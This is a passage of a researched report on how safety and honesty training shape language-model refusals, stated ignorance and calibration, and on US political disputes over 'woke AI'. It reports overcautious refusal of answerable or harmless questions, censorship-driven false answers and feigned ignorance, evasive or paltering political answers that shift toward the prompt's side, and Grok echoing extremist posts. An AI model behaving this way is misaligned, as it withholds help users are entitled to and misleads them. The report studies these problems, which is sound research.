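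This matters for refusals that misdescribe a request, such as the earlier reply about blowing up a balloon. Comparing the reasons given in refusals with the model's internal harmfulness signal would show how often the two conflict.

### Do safety refusals and stated ignorance share machinery?

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set has one prompt that is unanswerable because it concerns something fictional or unverifiable, one that is unsafe because it concerns a real but sensitive target, and an answerable version of each. For instance, a set might consist of four requests for a phone number that differ only in whose number the user wants.

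The researchers tested three instruction-tuned models and a further-trained version of each. They calculated one direction for refusals due to ignorance and another for safety refusals. In the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across models, so they overlapped substantially.

A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also identified refusals due to ignorance with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals due to ignorance identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The two kinds of refusal diverged sharply only in the final layers, where refusals due to ignorance became associated with words about available information and safety refusals with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues infer that a model first decides to refuse and then selects the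 reason.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar structure across 11 categories of refusal. The categories had different directions but shared a core of features, and steering mainly affected how the model refused.

If a model decides to refuse before it determines why, it could give the wrong reason and claim not to know something it knows. Neither study shows that this happens. Son and colleagues' unanswerable prompts mostly concern things that don't exist, so their results may not apply to real facts such as the poverty rate. Son and colleagues also kept only prompts that every model handled as intended, which excludes the borderline cases where a model is most likely to give the wrong reason.

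Their checks on the trained models provide more direct evidence about honesty. They gave each original model further training on safety data alone, then tested it on TriviaQA. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1% → 48.5% | 19.8% → 19.2% | 17.2% → 32.3% | 76% → 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.3% → 39.5% | 30.3% → 20.6% | 24.5% → 40.0% | 60% → 66% |
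| Gemma 2 9B | 68.2% → 45.5% | 19.6% → 12.6% | 12.2% → 41.9% | 78% → 78% |

All three models answered far fewer questions, but none gave more wrong answers. Accuracy on the questions they still answered fell in one model, rose in another and barely changed in the third. This is close to what theory predicts if refusal training makes models answer fewer questions without making their remaining answers less reliable. The drop in answers would not have shown up on an over-refusal benchmark, because all three models refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts after the same training.

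The safety data may not be the only cause. Son and colleagues did not train a comparison version on the same amount of ordinary data, and all three models also lost accuracy on MMLU. The effect also depended on earlier training. When the models had first learned to decline questions they could not answer, adding the safety data increased their correct TriviaQA answers.

The results also don't show what the models said when they refused, so we can't tell how many of the new refusals were feigned ignorance. Researchers could find out by sorting the refusals by their wording and checking whether the model can still pick out the right answer.

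## Training models to say they do not know

In those experiments, the extra refusals were a side effect of safety data. Other researchers deliberately train models to decline questions they can't answer, or to accurately state their confidence in each answer. Their results help show whether post-training always damages honesty or whether the damage depends on what developers reward.

### Learning from examples of "I don't know"

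*Alignment for Honesty*, an early attempt, used supervised fine-tuning on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model. The researchers had the model answer each of 8,000 trivia questions ten times. In the simplest version, they counted a question as known if at least one answer was right. They then trained the model to give one of its own correct answers to each known question and to reply "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question" to the rest.

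Another version expressed the model's success rate in words, with phrases such as "I'm not completely sure about this". A third, called Multisample, kept every correct attempt as a training example and replaced every wrong one with the apology. If the model got a question right in three of ten attempts, the training data contained three correct answers and seven apologies for that question.

The researchers measured caution by comparing the model's answers before and after training. Their "prudence" score is the share of questions the model declines among those it can't answer correctly before or after training. "Over-conservativeness" is the share of its earlier correct answers that it now withholds. These are the results on TriviaQA:

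| Version | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that allows the apology, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Simplest training | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Accuracy here includes replies in which the model says it does not know but still gives the right answer. The original model answered every question, and the scores imply that the Multisample version still answered at least 70% of them.

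The training also worked on unfamiliar questions. The Multisample model declined to answer 86% of 1,000 questions about scientific papers published too late to be in its training data, compared with 29% for the original model with the special prompt. But it also declined 9% of 1,000 easy questions that it almost certainly could answer. On a set of ordinary search questions, it declined to answer 24% of those it had previously got right. Its helpfulness on other tasks, such as summarising and creative writing, hardly changed.

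The researchers also trained a comparison model on the same 8,000 questions but gave it the correct answer to every one, including the roughly 25% it was unlikely to know. Its accuracy on the easy questions fell from 100% to 87.7%. The researchers suggest that training a model to answer beyond its knowledge teaches it to make things up. If so, ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less honest even when the training data includes no safety examples.

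The method assumes that when a model gives a wrong answer, it doesn't know the right one. This is a reasonable assumption for trivia, but it doesn't hold for the Chinese models that gave false answers about censored subjects they knew about. Training those models this way could replace a false answer with feigned ignorance, and their prudence score would improve as a result.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

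A fixed apology doesn't tell the user whether the model had no idea or was only slightly unsure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to give an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Their reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

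p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model's average score is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. The average score is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A model that is 60% likely to be right earns an average of 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%.

Some other ways of scoring confidence would encourage deliberate errors. If the reward used a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of −0.19 by giving its best answer and stating 50% confidence. But it could earn 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

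Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
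|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model in the middle row scored as if it always claimed 100% confidence. It was wrong 37% of the time on HotpotQA and 46% of the time elsewhere, and its calibration errors matched those error rates. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.50 in both cases, no better than chance.

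Puri told MIT EECS, in *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. That is true of all the question sets except HotpotQA, where the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model answered more questions correctly.

Both trained versions used the same base model and questions, so the comparison is strong evidence that the reward matters. Its one flaw is that the version rewarded only for correctness never practised stating a confidence during training. Asking that version to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, so a better prompt would not close the gap. A version that practised stating its confidence without being rewarded for accuracy would show how much of the improvement came from practice.

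The method lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point but lengthened the average reply from 92 tokens to 249. Without the written analysis of uncertainty, replies averaged 113 tokens and the calibration error was 0.09. The model attaches a confidence to its answer instead of declining, so it need not answer fewer questions. Users can decide how much confidence they require.

### Training with a varying penalty

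Wu and colleagues first tried the penalty for wrong answers from Kalai and colleagues' work. For each training question, they picked a required confidence level at random, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to match. The model's refusal rate barely changed as the required confidence rose, though it should have increased. The model also declined to answer too often even when errors carried no penalty.

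They then had the model state its confidence and calculated its average reward across all possible thresholds. At each threshold, the model's answer counts only if its stated confidence meets that threshold. If all thresholds are equally likely, this average equals the reward that Damani and colleagues used. The model no longer has to learn a separate policy for each penalty, since a user can apply any threshold afterwards.

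Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very difficult problems, and on the factual questions in SimpleQA. The calibration errors below use a smoothed version of the usual measure.

| Version | BeyondAIME accuracy | BeyondAIME calibration error | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
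| Before this training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 6.2% | 0.82 |
| After training with the averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.46 |

Training the same model only for correctness raised its BeyondAIME accuracy to 36.1% but left the calibration error at 0.56.

Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill a model can learn separately from facts. The SimpleQA results only partly support this. The model got better at ranking its answers, with AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.70, but it remained badly overconfident.

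The published scores imply that, if the model declined whenever its confidence was below 50%, training it to express doubt about mathematics would reduce the share of SimpleQA questions it answered from between 80% and 92% to between 40% and 52%. The model would give fewer false answers about other subjects, but at most about 11% of its remaining answers would be right, even though it had at least 50% confidence in each.

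### Rewarding agreement only when it is correct

A model's stated confidence can vary even when its answer stays the same. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models so that agreement among repeated answers would show how likely those answers were to be right.

During training, the model answers each question eight times. A correct answer earns 1 point plus a bonus for the share of the other seven answers that agree with it. A wrong answer earns a bonus for the share of those seven that disagree with it. The weight on this bonus rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

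Suppose three answers give the correct US poverty rate of 11.4% and the other five say 15%. With a weight of 1, each correct answer earns 1 + 2/7, or about 1.29 points, and each wrong one earns 3/7, or about 0.43. If the five wrong answers were all different, each would earn 1 point. The training encourages correct answers to agree and wrong ones to differ, so that the model no longer repeats a misconception as consistently as a fact it knows.

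Yu and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA without supplying its paragraphs, then tested them on that set and three others. They calculated confidence from how widely 16 answers to the same question varied in meaning. The table gives averages over the four sets.

| Model | Accuracy: original → correctness only → with agreement reward | Calibration error: original → correctness only → with agreement reward |
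|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% → 45% → 43% | 0.17 → 0.19 → 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 34% → 33% | 0.26 → 0.26 → 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 43% → 44% → 44% | 0.20 → 0.21 → 0.13 |

The arrows compare three versions of each model, the original and two trained separately from it. The agreement reward improved calibration in every case, and accuracy was at most two percentage points lower than with training for correctness alone. Both parts of the reward are necessary. When the researchers rewarded only the pattern of agreement, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3%, because a model can earn that reward by giving many different wrong answers.

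Yu and colleagues also tested the reward from Damani and colleagues. Models trained with it still had average calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20, and their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than agreement did in the original models. These results are weaker than the original MIT result, though the models and tasks differed.

The agreement method helps little when a user asks a question only once, because the model still gives a single answer without expressing doubt. Someone has to sample more answers, compare them and decide when to withhold the result. The method gives better evidence of what the model knows, but another part of the system has to report that evidence.

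### When training makes models decline too much

Training a model to express uncertainty can also lead it to withhold answers it knows. In the same tests, a method that rewarded Mistral only for stating its confidence accurately led it to decline 34.5% of HotpotQA questions and 27.6% of those in another set.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, studied this problem in models that receive documents from a search system. They used R-tuning, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. The table below shows results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after that training. The last column is a Brier score (lower is better).

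| Documents supplied | Coverage | Known questions declined | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% → 81.0% | 0% → 10.5% | 0.245 → 0.191 |
| Ten irrelevant | 63.7% → 28.3% | 35.5% → 67.8% | 0.325 → 0.408 |
| One relevant and nine irrelevant | 100% → 93.0% | 0% → 6.6% | 0.079 → 0.127 |

With no documents, the model's calibration improved, but it declined about a tenth of the questions it could answer. With ten irrelevant documents, it declined two-thirds of those questions and its calibration got worse. The model had learned to say "I don't know" more often without learning to ignore irrelevant documents.

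Including irrelevant documents in the training examples reduced this problem. After such training, the model declined 27.0% of known questions when it received ten irrelevant documents, but it also declined 17.1% of them when one of the documents contained the answer. Overall, the best-calibrated versions were trained only on correct answers and never declined. Over-refusal can therefore come from training a model to say it does not know, as well as from safety data, and a model that declines more is not necessarily better calibrated.

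### Declining for the right reason

A model can also be right to decline a question but give the wrong reason. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this by taking questions and documents that models could originally handle and introducing six kinds of problem, including contradictions, missing facts and false assumptions. Some changes were mild enough that the model should still answer. Otherwise, it had to decline and select the code for the correct reason.

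Claude 4 Sonnet did best with single documents, declining for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases where it should have declined. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. GPT-4o failed to decline in 4.3% of the single-document cases where it should have, but it declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

Models often chose "missing information" when the real problem was something else, such as an ambiguous question. This fits Son and colleagues' suggestion that a model first decides to refuse and then picks a reason. These wrong choices show that a model's claim to lack information can be a poor guide to why it declined. They don't show that the models feigned ignorance, because the documents really were defective.

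Muhamed and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo 2 trained with SFT alone and with DPO added. At every size tested, the DPO version was better at declining for the right reason, and with 7 billion parameters it scored 3.4 times as high. Preference training can therefore improve this kind of honesty, although even the largest DPO version scored only 19.3%.

### How often leading models admit ignorance

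Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA and showed that accuracy alone can hide a large difference in errors. AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, counts errors and abstentions separately. Its main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention scores zero.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. In a late-2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The 2025 and 2026 scores are not exactly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced some questions and corrected others by October 2026.

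The index and accuracy together show what the models did when they lacked an answer. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46, so it answered about 22% of questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly.

Gemini 4 Carbon was not among the top three for accuracy, so it answered no more than about 66% of questions correctly. Its higher index implies that it got at most 12% wrong and declined or partly answered at least 22%. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one at most about 35% of the time. Two leading models with broadly similar knowledge can therefore differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer when they don't know.

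A model can also get a low error rate by declining almost every question. In an earlier 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis, the model with the lowest "hallucination rate", at 1%, had only about a billion parameters. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so it doesn't measure how many questions the model can answer.

Developers now have more reason to discourage guessing than they did when most benchmarks gave no credit for declining to answer. In its October 2026 update, Artificial Analysis gave accuracy on this test 10% of its Intelligence Index and a low hallucination rate another 5%. A model might answer 60% of questions correctly and 20% wrongly, and decline the rest. Guessing on half of the questions it declined would lower its combined score unless about nine in ten of those guesses were right.

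### Combining safety refusals with stated ignorance

None of these training methods was designed to measure how safety refusals affect the way models admit ignorance. The closest evidence comes from Son and colleagues, who found that safety data reduced correct TriviaQA answers in ordinary models but increased them in models that had already learned to admit ignorance. This suggests that the two kinds of training can affect each other, but it doesn't show whether the remaining refusals were honest.

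*Alignment for Honesty* addresses the opposite effect, that of honesty training on safety. It reports that teaching a safety-trained model to admit ignorance did not make the model less safe. It did not vary the amount of safety training to see how this changed the model's admissions of ignorance.

The controlled experiment that would isolate the effect of refusal data could also measure this interference if researchers added versions of the model trained on examples of stated ignorance, with and without safety refusals. They would also need to vary the wording of the examples, because the apology in *Alignment for Honesty* could also serve as a refusal to discuss a forbidden subject. If a model were trained to use it for both purposes, users could not tell whether the model lacked the answer or was refusing to give it.

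## Political claims that safety training makes AI lie

When users cannot tell whether a model lacks an answer or is withholding it, they may suspect its developer of a hidden motive. Elon Musk and the Trump administration go further and accuse developers of training models to produce false statements for political reasons.

### What Musk and the US government have said

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Musk wrote on Twitter, "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly." The next year he founded an AI company, xAI, and has promoted its chatbot, Grok, as a truth-seeking alternative.

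President Trump took up the argument in July 2025 with executive order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order says that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". Trump said at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

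The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that developers built according to two principles:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Truth-seeking | The model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory |
| Ideological neutrality | The model does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers do not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them |

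The truth-seeking principle sets much the same standard as the research on calibration and stated ignorance. The order never mentions refusal training or safety training in general. It attributes the problem to "ideological biases or social agendas", so the claim that safety training makes AI lie is broader than anything in the order.

A second order, from December 2025, concerns state laws. Executive order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". It told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides such laws. Calling these outputs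 "truthful" presumes that they were true before they were altered, which has to be checked case by case.

### What agencies have done

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies carry out presidential policy, turned the July order into purchasing rules. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the office's director, Vought (2025), gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their policies. New contracts for language models must require compliance with both principles, and agencies must give staff a way to report answers that violate them. The guidance restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

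The guidance requires agencies to ask a vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users, and a way to send feedback. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, benchmark scores for honesty and accuracy, and a description of what the safety filters block. A vendor could therefore meet the minimum without testing whether its model tells the truth. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

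The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has written a contract clause for AI. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, August 2026). The GSA incorporated some public comments and issued the clause at the start of October, before formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). It was set to take effect on October 19 (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, *'Hallelujah'*, 2026).

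Later that month, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders a memo supporting the two principles, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The budget office's rules exempt national security systems but encourage agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.

The December order has had less effect so far. The White House still listed it among Trump's AI policies in June 2026, in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In July the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Comments closed on July 31, and the statement still appears to be a proposal. By then Colorado had repealed the law criticized in the December order, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump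 administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The FTC objects to the replacement law as well.

### Gemini's images and Grok's posts

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures that showed the Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse. The July order cites an incident of this kind without naming the product, and says the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy".

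Google partly agreed. It said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. Google did not say how much of this came from training and how much from instructions added to users' requests. Still, an effort to avoid one kind of harm had led a released product to misrepresent history, which makes this the best American example for people who say that such efforts produce falsehoods. But the example concerns pictures, and a picture of a Black Founding Father does not show that the chatbot would have given a false answer if asked who signed the Constitution.

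The order's other two examples are instead an unequal refusal and a moral judgment. In the first, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. In the second, a model said that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would find this absurd, but no factual test can show that a moral judgment is a lie.

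Critics of the campaign against "woke AI" point to Grok. In July 2025, two weeks before Trump signed the order, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that fed the bot instructions. It said this code was separate from the underlying language model. The update made Grok prone to echoing users' extremist posts for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering.

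The Grok incident shows that instructions meant to make a chatbot more candid can make it repeat falsehoods. On xAI's account, safety training did not cause the posts. The incident is also poor evidence about what happens when a developer removes safety training, because the model stayed the same.

### Three different accusations

People who say that safety training makes AI "lie" may mean that models state falsehoods, withhold facts or take sides on contested questions, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

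| Accusation | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models state falsehoods | Gemini's images; shopping assistants that misreported products after preference training | The images are one incident, and the shopping assistants had no harmlessness training |
| Models withhold facts | Over-refusal of harmless requests; fewer trivia answers after training on safety data | An open refusal is not a lie |
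| Models take sides | Left-leaning scores from reward models; survey ratings of chatbots' answers | Researchers have not traced the lean to safety training |

False statements are the most serious of the three, but the evidence that harmlessness training causes them in American models is the weakest. When Son and colleagues trained three models on safety data, none gave more wrong answers to trivia questions. Chinese models do deny facts they can supply, but they do so on subjects where the Chinese government wants a particular account.

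The Colorado dispute also concerns falsehoods, but the output is often a prediction about a person. Suppose a lender's model correctly estimates that one applicant has a 10% chance of default and another has 14%. If a fairness rule leads the lender to approve both loans, the estimates stay accurate and only the decision changes. If the developer lowers the 14% to 10% so that more people in the second applicant's group get loans, the model's estimate becomes false. But if the 14% had instead come from faulty records and the real risk was 10%, the same change would correct an error.

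The National Consumer Law Center relies on cases of the last kind. Its *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that addressing bias always makes a system less accurate. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes a somewhat narrower FTC concern, that a developer that fears liability may change its outputs to reduce differences between groups without adequately telling users. Whether that makes the outputs less true depends on the data behind them, so neither side can settle the question for all cases.

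### Does training for truth make models lean left?

There is better evidence that models take political sides, but why they do is uncertain. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models. If a reward model scores one side's opinions higher, preference training may push a chatbot toward that side.

Researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair contained a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. Three public reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

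Preference data mixes many goals, so Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models to do nothing but prefer true statements to false ones. They started from base Pythia models of three sizes, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and used four datasets:

- *TruthfulQA*'s questions about misconceptions
- FEVER, which contains claims based on Wikipedia
- SciQ, a set of science questions
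- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models

They repeated the training five times for each combination of model and dataset, holding back different examples each time. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. If the 12 results were independent coin tosses, 11 or more would favor the left about 0.3% of the time. But the results are not independent, because they share three base models and one set of political statements.

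The lean varied by topic and usually grew with model size. The figures below are the reward for right-leaning statements minus the reward for left-leaning ones, calculated from the paper's regression results. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order within each column are comparable.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
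| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Fulay and colleagues checked two possible explanations for the lean. One was that the truth datasets contained political material. They found some in about 2% of *TruthfulQA* and less than 1% of the other sets, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change. They removed these examples before training, and the lean still appeared.

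The other possible explanation was writing style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for instance, a model could learn to penalise the word. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar political lean on the machine-written facts, so style may explain that result. On the other three datasets, its scores were not clearly related to those of the larger models.

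The left-leaning statements on climate change could plausibly have been more accurate, since one side's statements may conflict with established science. Accuracy is a less convincing explanation for labor unions and the death penalty, where many disagreements are about values. The models trained on truth data leaned left much more strongly on labor unions, and they leaned right on the death penalty.

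The left lean could also have arisen because the base models learned from pretraining which opinions tend to appear alongside scientific language, or because GPT-3.5 wrote better statements for one side. Fulay and colleagues also warn that their models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth. Training the same models to prefer the false statements would help test these explanations. If the models then leaned right, the original lean would be related to truth, or at least to whatever separates true from false statements in these datasets, but if they still leaned left, it would have another cause.

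This study makes it harder to blame harmlessness training for every left-leaning answer, because the models trained on truth data saw no harmlessness or refusal examples. But it doesn't rule out harmlessness training as a contributor. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models leaned further right and moved left after post-training that mixed several goals. They tested only reward models, so the size of the effect on a finished chatbot is unknown.

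The July order requires models to be both truthful and politically neutral, but training small reward models for truth alone made most of them less neutral by this measure.

### Vague answers to political questions

A model can also avoid a political question without refusing to answer it. Liang and colleagues, who trained the misleading shopping assistants, also looked for misleading language in political answers from five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They most often found "weasel words", vague phrases such as "many experts say" that avoid a firm statement.

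When asked for political opinions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used such phrases in 36% of answers and GPT-4o-mini in 83%. On questions that raised conspiracy theories in bad faith, GPT-4o-mini used them in 91% of answers. Vagueness is worse on these questions because many of them have a clear factual answer.

Adding a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint to the prompt made other faults more common. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36%, and its rate of paltering (misleading with true statements) rose from zero to 19%. This resembles sycophancy because the model's answers became more misleading when the prompt favoured a side.

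Preference training also made vague wording more common. In the models that Liang and colleagues trained only to satisfy users, weasel words rose by about 9.8% on the political questions, and paltering (using true statements to mislead) rose by 4.1%.

Vague wording is also arguably not always a fault. "Some economists argue that a higher minimum wage costs jobs" may be a fair account of a real disagreement, though the same phrasing would mislead if used about whether the moon landings happened. Liang and colleagues used a language model to label the answers. When they asked people to do similar labelling, the people barely agreed with one another (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the model matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time. The truth-seeking principle requires models to acknowledge uncertainty, so an agency that counted every hedge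 as evasion would penalise some of the behaviour the order demands.

### Measuring political bias in finished chatbots

AI companies began publishing their own tests soon after the July order. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model graded the answers for faults such as stating a personal opinion, covering only one side or refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the company's models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones.

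OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations are not about politics, so it is a poor measure of how often ChatGPT gives slanted answers to political questions.

Anthropic published a test in November 2025 that used 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asked for the same kind of help on opposing sides of an issue, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A Claude model judged whether the two replies were equally helpful.

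| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Gemini and Grok, the chatbots behind the two best-known incidents, scored almost the same. A single scandal therefore does not reliably predict how a company's later models will handle ordinary political requests. Anthropic said it had used reinforcement learning to encourage even-handedness, so post-training can be used to reduce a political slant as well as create one.

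In both cases a company designed the test, chose the grader and had an interest in the result. An independent survey from May 2025 had less favorable results. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw a left lean in nearly all the models' answers. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived lean.

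The survey measured how partisan answers sounded to readers, but a true statement can sound partisan. Anthropic's test doesn't measure honesty either, because a model that wrote equally misleading essays for both sides could get a perfect score. To test whether a slanted model is also dishonest, researchers would need to ask about checkable facts that are awkward for each side and see whether the model misstates any that it gets right when asked neutrally.

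### Can a government test of truth distort answers?

Critics of the federal policy argue that it could cause the problem it is meant to solve. In comments to the FTC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and its co-signers said the proposal would have the agency decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. EFF (2026) says this would mean judging viewpoints, in violation of the First Amendment, and warns that vague rules would let officials improperly pressure developers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urge the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

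Objections have also come from the right. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute say in *Public Comment re* (2026) that replacing many regulators with one does not help if the result still burdens expression. The law firm ZwillGen says in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the proposal rests on a misunderstanding of both how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Arnold & Porter expect companies to complain that the FTC has not clearly defined "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives".

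The theory of reward training shows how such pressure could affect a model. Suppose a model gives an accurate but politically awkward answer 70% of the time and says that experts disagree the other 30%. A developer worried about losing a federal contract takes one point off the accurate answer's score. With β at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, the model learns to give the accurate answer only 24% of the time. It would learn to avoid that answer just as much if the developer took off the point because the answer might offend a minority group.

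Supporters reply that the rules leave developers plenty of freedom. The July order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, and presents its principles as conditions for government purchases. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) or test results, and don't have to prove that every answer is neutral.

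The FTC's proposal also relies on disclosure. According to Arnold & Porter, it exempts ordinary hallucinations and concerns companies that deliberately steer a model toward a goal users would not expect. A company can avoid liability by disclosing that goal truthfully and clearly, though a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. The FTC would probably argue that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

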